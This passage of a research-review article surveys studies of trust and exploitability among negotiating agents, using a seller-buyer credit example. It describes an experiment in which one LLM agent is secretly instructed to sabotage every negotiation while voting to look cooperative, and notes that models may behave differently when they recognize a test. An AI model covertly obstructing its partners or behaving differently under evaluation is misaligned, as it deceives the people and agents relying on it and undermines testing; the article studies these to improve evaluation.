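Most of this research concerns games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of the sale. The seller's guarantee still holds, because it limits the seller's own losses whatever the buyer earns. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, deal directly with games where the players' interests partly overlap. Their agent weighs its confidence in a prediction about the other player against a chosen safety margin. All these limits reduce how much the seller can lose from a wrong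 guess, but they don't make the buyer more likely to pay.

### Judging trust correctly and failing to use it

LLM agents can also form an accurate opinion of a partner and then fail to act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, such as a permit scheme for freight hubs in Chicago. Each deal settled five issues, with four options per issue, and needed four of the five votes. The agents took turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds. Each had private scores for the options and a private minimum score below which it was better off without a deal.

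One of the five agents, the aviation safety board in the Chicago example, had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The researchers set its minimum above the highest possible score and told it to keep its words and votes consistent with its cover. They also told it that it could look cooperative by voting with the majority whenever its vote wasn't decisive. In every game, between 7 and 10 deals met the minimums of all four honest agents. They could pass such a deal without the saboteur, but only if all four agreed.

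Some of the honest agents were easy-going. The rest were "hard bargainers", instructed to reject barely acceptable deals unless they had good evidence that the other agents would offer nothing better. A hard bargainer's behavior can look much like a saboteur's.

Agents carried nothing from one game to the next except a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating it:

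- *Beta reputation*: the model counts good signs, such as accepting an offer that meets its stated conditions, and bad signs, such as inventing a new objection after others have met the old one. A program then calculates the score. Rejecting offers doesn't count as a bad sign in itself.
- *Rubric*: the model rates each partner on five fixed measures, including how often its rejection sank a deal that failed by one vote and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. It chooses how to weight them.
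- *Free-form*: the model chooses its own criteria.

With beta reputation, each game adds one unit of evidence, divided between good and bad in proportion to the signs, and older evidence shrinks by a tenth per game. The score is

trust = (good evidence + 1) / (good evidence + bad evidence + 2)

For instance, three good signs and one bad sign in the first game give (0.75 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 0.58. With the other two methods, the new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the model's rating for the latest game.

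Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because the other models either reached agreement almost every time or accepted deals below their own minimum. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. Over all 20 games in the main setting, with two hard bargainers, free-form judgment was the best method for Gemini (98%) and the worst for Grok (75% to 89%), while the rubric was the worst for Gemini and the best for Grok. Beta reputation scored at least 89% for both.

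Yet trust scores alone didn't significantly raise the share of games that ended in a deal. The researchers then added instructions on how to use the scores. These said that a deal trusted partners support is probably close to the best available, and that an agent should assume it won't get an untrustworthy partner's vote and satisfy everyone else. To test whether any improvement came from better use of the scores or from better scores, the researchers also gave agents with these instructions the scores from the first experiment. The table gives the agreement rates for Grok in groups with one hard bargainer. Without trust scores, the rate was 45.5%.

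| Method | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions | Scores formed with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

The *trust-agreement gap* is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores, under any instructions, minus the rate it does reach. Nobody can test every instruction, so the replay gives only a lower bound on the gap. That bound was between 16.5 and 30.5 points, but only 3.5 to 8 points in groups with two hard bargainers, which could be due to chance.

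Some of the improvement may come from the advice about counting votes. When the researchers gave Grok the instructions with random scores, groups with one hard bargainer reached agreement 55.5% of the time, close to the 58% with scores from the rubric. With every score fixed at 0.5, the rate was 49%. Across both models and both kinds of group, informative scores did better than fixed ones in all twelve comparisons and better than random ones in eleven, though some of the margins were small.

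Many negotiations failed because a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected a deal that all the honest agents could accept. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it reasoned in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's "no" made its own vote decisive. Gemini mostly disregarded its trust scores when it held out, and the instructions had little effect on it.

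The scores also led to some unwarranted distrust. With the rubric, most of Gemini's votes on proposals from agents it distrusted concerned honest hard bargainers, and only 27% to 30% concerned the saboteur. The saboteur was also fairly easy to detect, because it had to obstruct deals in every game to get what it wanted. A patient exploiter would have supported 19 deals and cheated on the twentieth, and these experiments don't show whether any of the three methods would cope with that.

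### Punishing a partner who means well

A low trust score may also result from a disagreement about what is fair. Suppose two firms can cooperate in one way that earns them 6 and 2, or in another that earns them 3 each. The first gives the higher total and the second is more equal, so an honest firm could defend either. If the firms insist on different options, both get nothing.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when separately trained agents have different standards of cooperation. They adapted Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent, which defines cooperation as maximizing the players' combined reward, so that it could use other standards, including one that also penalizes inequality.

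In one test, two players on a grid could step onto a shared coin together, which gave the highest total payoff but favoured one of them, or pick up a coin of their own colour alone. A standard that favours more equal payoffs allows the less favoured player to take its own coin now and then. An agent trained for the highest total treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them. Cooperation between separately trained agents fell slightly when they shared a standard and sharply when they didn't. Tit-for-tat-style forgiveness would not fix this, because the partner will repeat the move.

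Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a *norm-adaptive* policy, in which an agent has a set of standards it regards as acceptable. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the move fits another standard in the set. If so, it picks again from the set at random. It punishes only if it detects cheating. In their simpler game, two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standards in common.

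The seller can make a similar check by allowing for buyers who settle their accounts quarterly. Say 80% of new buyers pay each bill when it is due, 10% pay at the end of the quarter and 10% are rule-only. After a buyer misses one bill, the chances that it belongs to each group become 21%, 53% and 26%. The seller now has a 74% chance of eventually getting its money, compared with 47% when it considered only two kinds of buyer, so it would do better to ask about payment dates than to cut the buyer off. A rule-only buyer can claim to pay quarterly, so the seller should keep its credit limit in place until the quarter ends and it can check the claim.

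A flexible agent can lose out even when its partner keeps its word. If one firm accepts either division and the other accepts only 3 each, they settle on 3 each, and the flexible firm loses the chance of 6. That is still better than nothing, but it rewards the other firm for being stubborn. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation, and their method doesn't remove it. The method also requires each agent to know the other's rewards, which companies have reason to hide or misstate.

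*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to several classes of opponent, but switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome when it finds evidence of exploitation. An opponent then has no reason to stubbornly keep to a strategy that holds the agent below its fair share. Designers still have to decide what counts as fair, and they may disagree.

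### Scoring both errors

An agent that trusts nobody scores best on a test where every partner cheats, and one that trusts everybody scores best where every partner is honest. The table shows why a test needs both kinds of partner, along with honest partners who make mistakes. Four sellers each make ten sales at the usual payoffs. The figures are the points each seller loses compared with making the best possible choice at every sale. In the middle column, the payment for the third sale gets lost if the seller ships first.

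| Seller's policy | Buyer who always pays | Honest buyer with one lost payment | Buyer who never pays unless forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship first | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Always cash on delivery | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Ship first, then cash for good after a default | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Ship first, then cash for two sales after a default | 0 | 10 | 24 |

Permanent distrust does very well in the outer columns, but after one lost payment it does slightly worse than demanding cash from the start. An average over the columns would hide this, and would also depend on how common the tester assumed each type of buyer was. It is therefore more useful to report losses from being cheated separately from losses from turning away honest partners. A fuller test would add a patient exploiter with a large final order and a partner who keeps a different convention.

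These losses still don't explain why an agent does badly. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes testing the properties behind cooperation one at a time. Tilli lists *baseline assumptions* (what an agent assumes about the unknown properties of others), *trustworthiness assessment* (how well it judges their trustworthiness) and exploitability as separate properties, and notes that baseline assumptions may strongly influence exploitability.

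A tester could use an agent's first move with a stranger to measure how likely it assumes strangers are to pay. Suppose that, compared with a cash sale, shipping before payment gains the agent 2 if the buyer pays and loses it L if the buyer doesn't. An agent that maximizes its expected profit on a single sale ships first only if it thinks the chance of payment is above L / (L + 2). If it ships when L is 6 but refuses when L is 18, it is acting as though between 75% and 90% of strangers pay. The tester could also ask the agent for its own estimate and compare it with this range to see whether the agent acts on that estimate.

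To measure exploitability, the tester would instead train or search for a counterpart that profits as much as possible, as in the Go and bargaining experiments. An agent that starts out trusting can score well on this test if it keeps its credit limits low and reacts quickly, while one that starts out suspicious can score badly if it bargains poorly.

Sarker and colleagues started Grok's free-form trust scores at 0.1 in some runs and 0.9 in others. The lower starting score raised the rate at which agents identified the saboteur by 14 percentage points, but agreement rates were 51.5% and 53.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

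Tilli also warns that an agent may cooperate only because it is too incompetent to see how it could cheat, and that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. An agent that ships first to every stranger may trust them, or it may not realize that they could keep the goods. Varying L helps tell these apart, because an agent that understands the risk should stop shipping when the possible loss becomes large enough.
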